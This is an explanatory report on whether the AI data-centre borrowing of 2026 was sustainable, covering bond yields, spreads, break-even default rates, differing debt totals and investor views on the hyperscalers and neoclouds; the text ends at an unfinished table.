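# Investor disagreement over whether the AI borrowing of October 2026 was sustainable

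## What was borrowed, and what would make it sustainable?

In 2026 technology companies borrowed several hundred billion dollars to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), which house specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. The biggest borrowers were the largest cloud-computing companies, known as hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Data-centre developers also borrowed, as did the neoclouds, newer and smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on debt. By October investors disagreed about whether this could continue. The writer Wolf Richter thought bond buyers were still complacent, and Alchemy Capital Management doubted that the cloud companies could keep borrowing this much, while other investors thought the companies and the market could cope. The two sides did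 not always mean the same thing by "sustainable", and published totals of the debt for the same month differ by as much as $300 billion.

### Why companies with so much cash began to borrow

A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in before capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. For most of the past decade, the hyperscalers had plenty of free cash flow and could build data centres with little borrowing.

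The five companies then borrowed more as their spending grew. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, published in September, gives figures for them compiled by the fund manager Vanguard. Their capital expenditure was $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and analysts expected $777 billion for 2026, more than three times the 2024 level. They sold $20.1 billion of bonds in 2024, less than half of what they had sold in 2020, then $93.3 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also found in its November report on financial stability that strong cash flows had held down the hyperscalers' need for debt until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

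Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs expected capital expenditure to take most, but not all, of the five companies' operating cash flow in 2026, the reporter 赵 wrote in July in *AI债务泡沫要破了？* ("Is the AI debt bubble about to burst?"). But that estimate is an average over very unequal companies, and the remaining cash also has to cover dividends, share buybacks, maturing debt and a reserve for bad years. Oracle's cash reserves were shrinking every quarter, according to *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times.

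A company short of cash can also sell new shares, and Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock. But this leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, whereas lenders have no claim on profits beyond their interest. Bonds also suit projects that take years to build. Most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for five years or longer, which secures the money for those years at a known cost, as the business-school magazine IESE Insight pointed out. Alphabet even sold a 100-year bond in February 2026.

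The neoclouds, by contrast, never had a large older business to draw on, so they had to borrow to buy chips at that pace.

### How a bond works

A company that sells a bond receives a lump sum from investors, pays them interest on fixed dates and repays the lump sum, called the face value, when the bond matures. The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of the face value. On $10 billion of bonds, a 6% coupon costs the company $600 million a year and a 7% coupon costs $700 million, a difference of $1 billion over ten years.

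The coupon on an ordinary bond does not change after the sale. If market interest rates rise, the company goes on paying $600 million on its old bonds and pays the higher rate only on new ones. Investors who hold the old bonds can sell them to other investors at any time, but nobody will pay full price for a 6% coupon when a new bond from the same company offers 7%. The price of the old bond therefore drops straight away, to the point where a buyer would earn 7% as well.

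That figure, the annual return to someone who buys at today's price, holds the bond to maturity and receives every payment, is the yield. For a bond with yearly interest C, face value F and n years left to run, the price P and the yield y satisfy

P = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + C/(1+y)ⁿ + F/(1+y)ⁿ

Each term is a future payment, reduced because the investor has to wait for it. At a yield of 7%, the $10 billion of 6% bonds are worth about $9.3 billion with ten years left to run, or about $8.8 billion with thirty years left. The holders have lost 7% or 12% on paper, even though the company has not missed a payment. Such losses can still make it harder for the company to sell new bonds. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, quoted John Briggs, head of US rates strategy at the bank Natixis North America, as saying that investors who see their AI-linked bonds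 lose value "will be less interested in buying new bonds".

The yield on a company's bonds depends partly on the yield on US government bonds (Treasuries). Investors can buy Treasuries instead, so a company has to offer more than the government does. The spread is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a Treasury of similar maturity, and traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors put in orders for $125 billion, and the 30-year portion carried a spread of 98 basis points, according to IESE Insight. At that spread, Meta would pay $98 million a year more in interest on $10 billion of bonds than the US government would.

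A year later yields were much higher. AFP reported on 6 October 2026 that Meta had had to offer more than 7%, and that riskier data-centre companies had gone above 9%. The 10-year Treasury yield had by then passed 5.3%, its highest since 2002, so most of a 7% yield was what investors could already earn on safe government debt. A rise in yields adds the same amount to Meta's interest bill whether it comes from Treasuries or from Meta's spread over them, but only the spread reflects investors' opinion of AI. Even the spread is an imperfect guide, since it also widens when companies offer more bonds than investors have room for.

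Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. A bond rated BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) is investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no junk, so a company that falls below investment grade loses a large group of buyers. S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). An investment-grade rating does not guarantee a low yield, though. In October some US data-centre developers were paying as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* ("AI competes for capital").

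### How large the surge was

AFP put the technology sector's borrowing at about $500 billion from January to September 2026, up from "next to nothing" in 2024. The AI-generated summary above the article in The Straits Times mistakenly gives that sum as the total borrowed "since 2024", which makes the surge look much slower than it was. "Next to nothing" is also imprecise, since Vanguard recorded $20.1 billion for 2024, but it gives the right idea of the change.

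At the end of October, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies and data-centre developers had sold more than six times as many bonds as in the same period of 2025. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest seller of bonds, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. The Federal Reserve used a wider definition, debt tied to "advanced computing", and found about five times as much by October as in the whole of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted only the five hyperscalers and found that they had sold $67 billion of bonds in a single week, as reported in 东方财富网's *高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). At the end of November, 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) put the worldwide total for the year to date at $599 billion, more than two and a half times the $226 billion for all of 2025.

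| Counted up to | Total for 2026 | Source | Borrowers | Types of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | $489bn | Goldman Sachs, in 中财网 | Cloud companies (about 40% of the total) and others | All AI-related debt |
| End of September | about $500bn | AFP, in The Straits Times | Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies | Not specified |
| Late October | nearly $368bn | Bloomberg, in 董 | Cloud companies and data-centre developers | Investment-grade and junk bonds |
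| October | over $680bn | Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes | Any borrower, for advanced computing | Public sales and some private ones |
| 8 November | $296bn | Goldman Sachs, in 东方财富网 | The five hyperscalers | Bonds |
| 29 November | $599bn | Market estimate, in 金融界 | Any borrower worldwide, for AI | Bonds, leveraged loans and private debt |

The Federal Reserve's total for October is higher than another count's total of $599 billion for the end of November. EconoTimes explains part of the difference. The Federal Reserve included Rule 144A securities, which companies sell privately and large institutions may then trade among themselves, but left out Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a company sells directly to a few investors. Neither total is therefore a subset of the other. The $599 billion includes $80 billion from November, so that count stood at roughly $519 billion at the end of October.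 This is consistent with AFP's $500 billion a month earlier, but it is at least $160 billion below the Federal Reserve's total. Since the smaller count includes loans and private debt as well as bonds, the gap probably comes mostly from different views of which borrowers and projects count as AI.

Bloomberg's $368 billion is lower because it covers only bonds, and only two groups of borrowers. Totals for the hyperscalers alone are lower still, and they vary by source. Vanguard put the five companies' total at $132 billion by the end of July. The Wall Street Journal, whose figures 赵 cited that month, put the total for six companies at $244 billion, but its six included the chip designer Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX and left out Microsoft. The Journal also counted bonds sold anywhere in the world. Vanguard presented its figure alongside the companies' share of US bond supply, which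 suggests that it left out much of what they sold in other currencies.

Estimates of AI's share of the bond market also need careful comparison because they cover different borrowers and bonds. The Federal Reserve estimates that advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that US nonfinancial companies sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group told AFP that AI accounted for 25% of all corporate bond sales. Vanguard puts the share at 11%, but it counts only five companies' bonds and includes banks in the total.

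The relevant total for judging whether the hyperscalers can carry their debts is the narrow one, around $300 billion by early November. For the load on lenders as a whole, it is $600 billion or more. These totals count money raised during the year, some of which will have gone to repay older debts. The Federal Reserve estimated that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing had reached more than $1.1 trillion, but it could not measure the private debt exactly. None of these totals include leases that companies have signed but not yet begun.

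In June the bank Morgan Stanley expected AI debt worldwide to exceed $570 billion in 2026, according to San Diego Sun's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. The late-November count had already passed that figure.

### Three tests of sustainability

Someone who calls this borrowing sustainable may mean only that the borrowers have enough cash to pay the interest, and the face value when it falls due. This is the test of *ability to pay*. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued along these lines in August. He told Reuters that companies with high earnings were doing the borrowing, and that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now" (*Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, The Star, 2026). Ability to pay can be checked against each company's accounts, and the answer may differ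 between Alphabet and CoreWeave. Williams's argument depends on high earnings, so it doesn't apply to borrowers without them.

In a second sense, *market access*, borrowing is sustainable if investors keep lending at rates the borrowers can afford. Access matters because the building programme needs new money every year, and because companies commonly repay a maturing bond by selling another. A financially healthy borrower can still have trouble if lenders already hold as much of its debt as they want. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, described something like this in October. In the Bloomberg report that 董 summarised, he judged the hyperscalers' businesses sound and demand for computing very strong, but conceded that the market was having short-term trouble absorbing so many bonds. The evidence for market access is yields, spreads and the size of investors' orders,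 which can change within days.

The hardest test is whether the investment earns an *adequate return*, meaning more than it costs. A data centre has to bring in enough to cover its running costs, the wear on its equipment and the interest on the money that built it. The European Central Bank wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that the share prices of AI companies "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations" while their debts keep growing. It added that circular financing, in which suppliers and customers fund one another, makes the real demand hard to judge. The companies will have spent the money before anyone knows whether the returns are adequate, which will take some years.

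A company can repay a loan even if the investment it funded loses money. Suppose a hyperscaler borrows $10 billion for five years at 7% and fills a data centre with chips that are worthless at the end of that time. The centre earns $2 billion a year after running costs, or $10 billion in all. The company owes its lenders $13.5 billion, made up of the $10 billion it borrowed and five years of interest at $700 million a year. The investment has lost $3.5 billion, so it fails the test of return. But the company can cover the shortfall with income from advertising or online shopping, so it makes every payment on time and can easily sell its next bond. Its lenders are repaid in full, and its shareholders bear the loss.

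Suppose a neocloud with no other business takes out the same loan, and its data centre does well, bringing in $3.5 billion a year. Over five years that is $17.5 billion, a good return. The loan, however, falls due after two years. By then the company has taken in $7 billion and paid $1.4 billion in interest, leaving $5.6 billion towards a debt of $10 billion. It needs to borrow the other $4.4 billion. If investors have become wary of AI debt and refuse to lend, the company defaults, even though its chips would have earned the remaining money within another sixteen months.

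Bondholders and shareholders have reason to care about different tests. A bondholder receives at most the coupon and the face value, so an investor who doubts that AI data centres will ever be profitable may still be content to own Alphabet's bonds. A shareholder in Alphabet gets whatever is left after lenders are paid, and so has more reason to worry about the return. Lenders to a neocloud must worry about the return almost as much as its shareholders do, because the company can repay them only from the data centre's earnings.

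## What did Wolf Richter and Alchemy Capital Management argue?

Wolf Richter runs Wolf Street, a website about finance and the economy. In October 2026, he complained that lenders were accepting too little extra return for the risk of AI debt. Alchemy Capital Management, an investment firm, doubted that about $240 billion of borrowing by cloud providers was sustainable, and it was rethinking its strategy. The reasoning behind these positions is not available. More than one firm may use Alchemy's name, and it is unclear which one this was.

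### Richter's case against the lenders

Richter's argument starts with bond buyers' desire for yield. Suppose a pension fund needs to earn 6% a year. When Treasuries yield 2%, the fund has to find bonds with a spread of four percentage points, and few borrowers pay that much unless they are risky. When Treasuries yield 5%, a spread of one point is enough, and the fund may never ask whether that is enough compensation for the risk of default. If many buyers behave like this, companies can borrow a great deal before they have to offer a larger spread.

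Goldman Sachs (2026) described the buyers in much the same way. In a video recorded in June, it said these bonds yielded almost 6% and that buyers were looking at that figure and "aren't remotely concerned about the health of these companies". This supports Richter's premise but does not establish his conclusion, because lenders to a very profitable company may have little reason for concern.

The other part of Richter's argument is that high share prices make the borrowers look safe. There is some sense in this, because a company valued at $2 trillion that owes $100 billion could repay everything by selling relatively few new shares. But share prices can fall much faster than a company can pay off its debts, and they are likely to fall just as lenders become nervous. Richter also distrusted the prices themselves. A year earlier, *Is it Really Different this Time?* (Richter, 2025) blamed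 the explosion in share prices on hype and on "piles of real money fortified by leverage", meaning borrowed money. If he was right, lenders were reassured by prices that other people's borrowing had helped to push up.

Richter was criticising lenders well before the hyperscalers began to borrow on this scale. Wolf Street's *Credit-Market Mania Crushed "Yield Spreads" & Risk Premiums*, an older article about junk bonds, described investors "chasing a little extra yield for a lot more risk". The spread on bonds rated BB, just below investment grade, had narrowed to 1.57 percentage points, the lowest since the late 1990s. In July 2025 he still described credit conditions as "ultra-loose" in *Fed's Rates Not Restrictive for Markets*. The complacency he saw was therefore not limited to AI, and his warnings are a poor guide to when trouble might come.

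Richter is right only if the spread is too small for the losses lenders should expect. On $10 billion of bonds, a spread of one percentage point brings in an extra $100 million a year. If a default would cost lenders 60% of their money, or $6 billion, the extra interest covers the average loss only when the chance of default is below about one in sixty each year. Lenders would also want a higher spread than that because nobody knows the true chance of default and the bonds can lose value without one. A few years without defaults would not prove Richter wrong, because defaults can be rare and still cost lenders more than the spread earns them.

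Richter's charge that buyers were ignoring the risk is more plausible for the hyperscalers than for CoreWeave. On 20 October the economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026), quoted a report that the yield on a five-year CoreWeave bond had risen from 10% in July to 15%. Prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would be unable to service its debts within five years. Buyers in that market were not ignoring the risk. The hyperscalers' bonds still paid far less.

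### What Alchemy's $240 billion might mean

Alchemy's figure is close to several published ones. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that S&P Global had counted $225 billion of bonds sold so far that year by hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal's total for six companies, also from July, was $244 billion. The bank BNP Paribas had forecast $250 billion of investment-grade bonds from the hyperscalers for the whole of 2026, according to Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026). The similarity makes it likely that Alchemy's $240 billion was roughly one year's bond sales, not everything the companies owed, but it does not establish which borrowing Alchemy meant because the published figures cover different companies and periods.

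If so, it makes more sense to worry about repeated borrowing. At 7%, the interest on $240 billion is $16.8 billion a year, which is small compared with the $777 billion that analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. But if the companies borrowed the same amount every year for four years and repaid none of it, they would owe $960 billion and pay about $67 billion a year in interest. They could afford this if their cash flow grew quickly enough, but their borrowing might grow too. AFP reported that Goldman Sachs expected the technology sector's borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, more than twice what the sector had raised in the first nine months of 2026. Chinn asked in Econbrowser whether borrowing could exceed cash flow by as much as the companies' spending plans required.

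Alchemy would be right if the borrowers couldn't repay their debt, lost access to the market or earned too little return. The right response depended on which of these it feared. A bondholder afraid of a glut of bonds might sell long-dated ones, whose prices fall furthest when yields rise. A shareholder might worry more about chipmakers, because companies that can't borrow will order fewer chips. What Alchemy owned and what it changed are unknown, so its statement shows unease at one firm but gives little to test beyond the general question of scale.

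### Why both could be right, and who disagreed

The two positions are compatible, because Alphabet could easily repay every bond on time and still pay its lenders too little for the risk. Conversely, a 15% yield may fairly compensate buyers of CoreWeave's bonds for the risk, but a company that has to pay 15% on new debt will struggle to keep borrowing.

The complacency Richter criticised would postpone the problem that worried Alchemy, because it keeps borrowing cheap. If lenders agreed with Richter, they would demand higher yields, and the same $240 billion of borrowing would be harder to sustain. A rate of 9% instead of 7% would add $4.8 billion a year in interest.

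Other investors were less worried. Victoria Fernandez, chief market strategist at Crossmark Global Investments, told Kitco in June that the hyperscalers' bonds were "high-quality" and that there was "high appetite" for them. The first point counters Richter's argument, since a small spread can be enough on a very safe bond, and the second counters Alchemy's. But she spoke before yields reached their October levels, and she raised the possibility that companies would return to the market "over and over". For her view to hold in October, the companies' profits had to stay strong and demand for their bonds had to keep growing with supply.

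Mohit Mittal, a chief investment officer at the bond manager Pimco, was more cautious. He told Fortune (2026) in March that large waves of capital spending had always brought a risk of overinvestment at some point, and that this one might lead to "a correction or a growth slowdown" within two years. His doubt was closer to Alchemy's than to Richter's because he was questioning how much the companies were building, which could be too much even if lenders had charged a fair price.

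## Were bond investors paid enough for the risk?

Richter thought the spread on AI debt was smaller than the losses lenders should have expected. Bond prices show how high the chance of default would have to be for expected losses to exceed the spread, but they can't prove Richter right or wrong, because nobody knows the true chance.

### The break-even default rate

Suppose an investor buys a company's bond and earns a spread s over Treasuries. Each year there is a probability h that the company defaults. If it does, the investor recovers a share R of the money and loses the rest, so the average loss is h(1 − R) a year. The spread only just covers this loss when

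h = s / (1 − R)

In late October the spread on US investment-grade bonds as a whole was 87 basis points, according to Bloomberg data in 杨宸's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场* (2026) ("Global investment-grade spreads hit an eighteen-month high as AI borrowing shakes credit markets"). Traders commonly assume that holders of unsecured bonds recover about 40% in a default, so the break-even default rate is 0.0087 / 0.6, or 1.45% a year. At that rate every year, a company's chance of defaulting within five years is 1 − (1 − 0.0145)⁵, or about 7%.

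The formula leaves out the interest that a company usually also misses when it defaults. Counting that lowers the break-even rate to about 1.37%. The recovery assumption matters more. If holders got back only 20%, which is conceivable for a company whose main assets are ageing chips, the spread would cover a default rate of 1.1% a year.

Actual default rates have been much lower than any of these figures. In the rating agency S&P's records, which go back to 1981, roughly 1% of investment-grade companies defaulted within five years. Even in 2008, fewer than one in 200 defaulted. If 1% default over five years and bondholders recover 40%, the average loss is about 12 basis points a year. A buyer of the whole index received about seven times that.

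This does not refute Richter's charge, because spreads have exceeded average default losses in most periods, including some that ended badly for lenders. Economists call this gap the credit spread puzzle. Much of it exists because spreads have to compensate lenders for more than the average loss.

Part of a corporate bond's extra yield over Treasuries compensates investors for illiquidity. An investor can sell $50 million of Treasuries within seconds at close to the quoted price. Selling the same amount of one company's bonds may take days, and the dealer who buys them will want a discount. If the discount is half a percent and the investor expects to sell after two years, the bond has to yield an extra 25 basis points a year to make up for it.

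Uncertainty about the default rate is harder to price, because the historical record comes mostly from companies that were not spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a new technology. An investor might think that a group of AI borrowers will probably default at the historical rate of 0.2% a year, but see a one-in-five chance that the AI business fails and the rate turns out to be 5%. The average is 1.16% a year, and a lender needs 70 basis points to cover it, which leaves only 17 of the 87 for illiquidity. Another investor who has read the same default records but puts the chance of failure at one in three needs 108 basis points and should refuse the bonds. If the AI business failed, many AI borrowers would also default together, so owning the bonds of twenty of them instead of one would help little.

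Investors can also lose money without a default. The ten-year bond in the earlier example lost about 7% of its value when its yield rose by one percentage point, or about 0.07% for each basis point. If the spread on such a bond widens by 12 basis points, the fall in price cancels about a year of the extra interest from a spread of 87 basis points.

By early November 2026, US investment-grade bonds had returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries that year, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis summarised in 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026) ("After the fall in US technology shares, Goldman sees pressure from AI debt building in credit markets"). Junk bonds had returned no more than Treasuries. A spread near 80 basis points should have earned investment-grade investors almost 0.7% over those ten months, so falling prices probably offset most of it. Investors who hold their bonds to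 maturity will still collect the full spread from every company that repays its debt, but those who had to sell in November had earned almost nothing for taking the risk.

### Why a thin spread attracted buyers

A spread of 87 basis points was low by past standards. The average over the previous ten years was about 109, although the panic of March 2020, when spreads briefly passed 350, raised that figure. This leaves the question of why lenders accepted a below-average spread in a year of record AI borrowing.

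By June 2026, the four biggest technology companies had sold more than $170 billion of bonds that year, over four times what they sold in an average year before the AI boom, yet spreads were at record lows. Max Lukianchikov, the speaker in Goldman Sachs's June video, attributed this to buyers focusing on yield instead of credit risk. He asked how long it could last, since the supply of bonds might at some point overwhelm demand.

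A buyer like the pension fund in the earlier example might think this way because, with Treasuries yielding 5%, it needs only a thin spread to reach its 6% target. Such funds therefore buy more corporate bonds when government yields are high, which raises the bonds' prices and narrows spreads further.

Total yields in October were close to that 6%. The ICE BofA index of US corporate bonds yielded 5.91% on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). The spread was about 87 basis points, so about 85% of that yield was what the US government paid to borrow.

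Market moves in September partly support Lukianchikov's explanation. The five-year Treasury yield passed 5% for the first time since 2007, while the spread on US investment-grade bonds narrowed by two basis points during the month, to 77. Pension funds and insurers kept buying because yields were higher, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *全球国债血流成河，企业债的平静令人不安* (2026) ("Carnage in government bonds, unsettling calm in corporate ones"). The MOVE index, which measures how much investors expect Treasury yields to swing, had risen to about 105, against a ten-year average of about 80. Corporate spreads have often widened after such turbulence, as they did in early 2023. 凤凰网 concluded that prices left almost no room for bad news.

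Buying for yield can be reasonable for the fund because it has pensions to pay, and at historical default rates a 5.91% yield is still about 5.8% after losses. But it could have bought Treasuries at around 5% and taken no default risk, so the choice depends on whether the extra 87 basis points is enough to compensate for that risk.

High Treasury yields and thin spreads can also occur together when the economy grows faster than expected. Companies then earn more and fewer of them default, so a smaller spread is fair. The market strategist Ed Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKET CALL*, attributed the recent rise in yields to such growth. 凤凰网 instead blamed oil prices and fear of inflation, which would eventually reduce companies' profits, though it agreed that profits were still good. Thin spreads are therefore weak evidence of complacency unless one knows why Treasury yields rose.

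### What AI borrowers paid

The investment-grade index is a poor guide to AI debt because it also contains the bonds of banks, drugmakers, utilities and many other companies. In September, AI-related borrowers paid a spread of around 115 basis points, according to Goldman Sachs, compared with 78 for the investment-grade market as a whole, according to ICE BofA. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters article published by KSL, compares the two figures. Lon Erickson, a portfolio manager at Thornburg Investment Management, told Reuters that Meta and Alphabet had consistently paid more than similarly rated companies. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said that some AA-rated borrowers were paying spreads closer to those of BBB companies, two full grades below.

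At an average spread of 115 basis points, and before any allowance for illiquidity, lenders would break even if 1.9% of these borrowers defaulted each year, or about 9% over the five years to 2031. Default is hard to imagine at Alphabet but easier to imagine at Oracle, whose rating is one step above junk. An average spread that is generous for one company may therefore be too low for another.

The managers Reuters interviewed wanted extra yield because the hyperscalers were selling so many bonds, and at such unpredictable times, that prices might fall after the sale. They did not expect the companies to default. On this account, the extra 37 basis points covered only the risk of falling prices, and Richter could still say that lenders were ignoring credit risk. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory was a partial exception, since he also worried about the "lack of visibility into that return on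 invested capital".

A lender who holds a bond to maturity can use the extra 37 basis points to cover default losses, even if the lender demanded the extra interest for another reason. But a lender who may have to sell early could lose that interest to a fall in the bond's price, leaving nothing to cover defaults. Erickson described investors who were hardly complacent, since they were holding cash to buy hyperscaler bonds at a better price if spreads widened further.

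The strain had grown by late October. Travis King, who runs US investment-grade bonds at Voya Investment Management, said that spreads were still narrow across the index as a whole but that there was havoc among individual bonds, 杨宸 reported. He added that good results from technology companies might only mean that they would spend even more. The spread on a SpaceX bond due in 2046 had reached 279 basis points, just enough to cover the losses if 4.65% of such bonds defaulted each year.

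The index can stay calm even when AI bond spreads move this much. If AI bonds made up 15% of the index and their spread doubled from 115 to 230 basis points, the index's spread would widen only from 78 to 95, still below its ten-year average.

The spread on investment-grade bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points in the same week, the widest since May 2025. This looks like strong evidence against complacency, though it is hard to say how much of the rise concerned AI, because 杨宸 also attributed it to oil prices and political turmoil in France. US bonds are a large part of any global index. If they made up half of this one at 87 basis points, the rest would have to average 171 to produce 129. Either lenders were demanding much higher spreads from companies outside the United States, or the two figures measure spreads differently.

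Professional investors disagreed about what the October widening in spreads meant. Lakshmanan R of the research firm CreditSights thought it was the start of a lasting change in the price of credit risk, caused by several global shocks at once. John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson thought the risks of AI debt were already so widely known that every new figure could move prices. His account, in which lenders constantly reassessed the risk, conflicts with Richter's view that they were hardly thinking about it.

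### Had lenders already imposed discipline?

Yardeni went further than Lloyd, arguing on 17 October, after a sharp fall in AI-related shares, that the bond market was already correcting the excesses. In the 1980s he had coined the term "bond vigilantes" for investors who sell a government's bonds when they think its policies are reckless, which raises the government's borrowing costs. He now applied it to lenders who were demanding wider spreads from "dodgier" AI borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle. He thought more expensive credit should "deflate the AI bubble without bursting it". Investors leaving AI bonds had moved into Treasuries and halted the fall in Treasury prices. He doubted that the trouble would cause a recession or a credit crunch across the economy.

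Lenders were distinguishing strong borrowers from weak ones. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 were trading at 80 cents on the dollar or less (Thoelcke, 2026, *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?*), while the index had barely moved. But an investor who had paid 100 cents for these bonds had lost at least a fifth of the money on paper by October, because later buyers wanted a much higher yield for the same risk. If the vigilantes were right in October, the original lenders had charged too little. Yardeni's reply therefore counters the claim that lenders were *still* complacent, and if anything supports Richter's view of their earlier behavior.

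Wider spreads also restrain a company only if it cares about the cost of borrowing. Bryan Whalen, a portfolio manager whom Thoelcke quoted, said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "does not seem concerned whether he borrows at 6%, 7%, or 8%". Whalen thought that getting the money was what mattered to Zuckerberg. If so, a wider spread pays Meta's lenders better without doing much to slow its borrowing. Yardeni himself doubted that tighter credit would slow capital spending much, because shortages of workers and materials, along with local opposition, were already holding up construction. If he was right, it is not obvious how more expensive credit could deflate the bubble, except by stopping the weakest companies.

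He also expected the largest AI companies, with government protection, to deal with the aftermath if weaker ones failed. This may be realistic, but lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to insist on a wide spread, so the discipline he described would weaken if many investors shared his confidence.

At about the same time, the heads of one large credit fund told investors in a letter that the borrowers might be the complacent ones. According to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026), they wrote that the technology industry might have become "too complacent" in counting on "unlimited debt capital". This suggests that the fund was at least considering whether to lend less.

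### Spreads in November

On 4 November the US investment-grade spread was about 89 basis points, below the year's high of 93, reached in March. 华尔街见闻 reported that Goldman Sachs's analysts expected the spread to rise slightly above that high by early December and then narrow a little, mainly because companies sell few bonds at the end of the year. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%.

Investment-grade spreads widened by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10% from its peak to its low, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). Even then, they had been wider about 77% of the time since the global financial crisis. Adding 11 basis points to September's spread of 77 gives 88, while adding them to late October's 87 gives 98, so it is unclear whether the forecast of a new high came true. Holders of ten-year bonds lost about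 0.8% from the widening, nearly as much as the spread paid them in a year.

Spreads were far wider for the most fragile companies, passing 1,200 basis points on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale. If investors recover 40% of their money after a default, a spread that wide covers the losses from a default rate of 20% a year. These bonds come from many industries, so the figure mostly reflects how lenders were treating weak companies in general.

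AI borrowers also had to pay more. Credit spreads had widened sharply by 12 November, according to the title of Daily Chartbook's *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026), which doesn't give the size of the increase. Blakeley wrote a week later that the yield on the highest-rated data-centre bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%. Part of that rise came from Treasuries. Data-centre companies have to pay more than the government, so Treasuries of the same maturity must have yielded less than 5% in January. By October, the ten-year Treasury yield had passed 5.3%. New AI bonds also came with larger concessions than other companies' bonds.

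The table converts the main spreads into break-even default rates, assuming 40% recovery throughout.

| Bonds and date | Spread (basis points) | Break-even default rate, per year | Over five years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment grade, 24 September | 77 | 1.3% | 6% | Bloomberg, in 凤凰网 |
| US investment grade, late October | 87 | 1.45% | 7% | Bloomberg, in 杨宸 |
| US investment grade, 4 November | about 89 | 1.5% | 7% | Goldman Sachs, in 华尔街见闻 |
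| US investment grade, ten-year average | about 109 | 1.8% | 9% | Bloomberg, in 杨宸 |
| AI-related borrowers, September | about 115 | 1.9% | 9% | Goldman Sachs, in KSL |
| SpaceX bond due in 2046, late October | 279 | 4.65% | 21% | Bloomberg, in 杨宸 |

By October, Richter's charge did not fit the hyperscalers well. Their lenders were asking for a spread about 50% higher than the market average, which would cover far more defaults than S&P has ever recorded among companies with such ratings. An investor could still think the spread too small, but only by assuming that AI had a substantial chance of failing and that its failure would bring down companies with very large profits from other businesses.

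The charge that investors were underpaid fits the rest of the index better, although Richter was not talking about that debt. Reuters found that spreads outside AI were close to their historical lows, partly because investors were looking for alternatives to AI bonds. If AI bonds made up 15% of the index and paid a spread of 115 basis points, the other bonds averaged only about 71. Many of the companies that issued those other bonds would also suffer in an AI slump, including utilities building power stations for data centres and banks that have lent to developers. A spread of 71 basis points still covers the losses from a default rate of 1.2% a year, nearly three times the rate of 2008, so investors in these bonds were underpaid only if they faced something worse than the financial crisis or had to sell before maturity.

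Investors seem most likely to have been complacent in the first half of the year. In June spreads were at record lows, although the technology companies had already sold more bonds than in the whole of 2025 and Lukianchikov expected AI spending to keep rising. Investors who bought a hyperscaler's bond in June received a smaller spread than those who waited until the autumn, for largely the same risk.

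## Can the largest cloud companies carry the debt?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could comfortably pay the interest on what they owed in October 2026, but they planned to spend much more. Whether they could carry the debt depended on how fast their cash flow grew and, if it grew slowly, how much of the planned spending they could still cancel. Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, was already rated close to junk and had more in common with the weaker borrowers.

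### Cash coming in and going out

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent more cash than it took in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its capital expenditure had more than doubled in a year. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* that Meta's free cash flow also turned negative. The figures below for Meta's operating cash flow come from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

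| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
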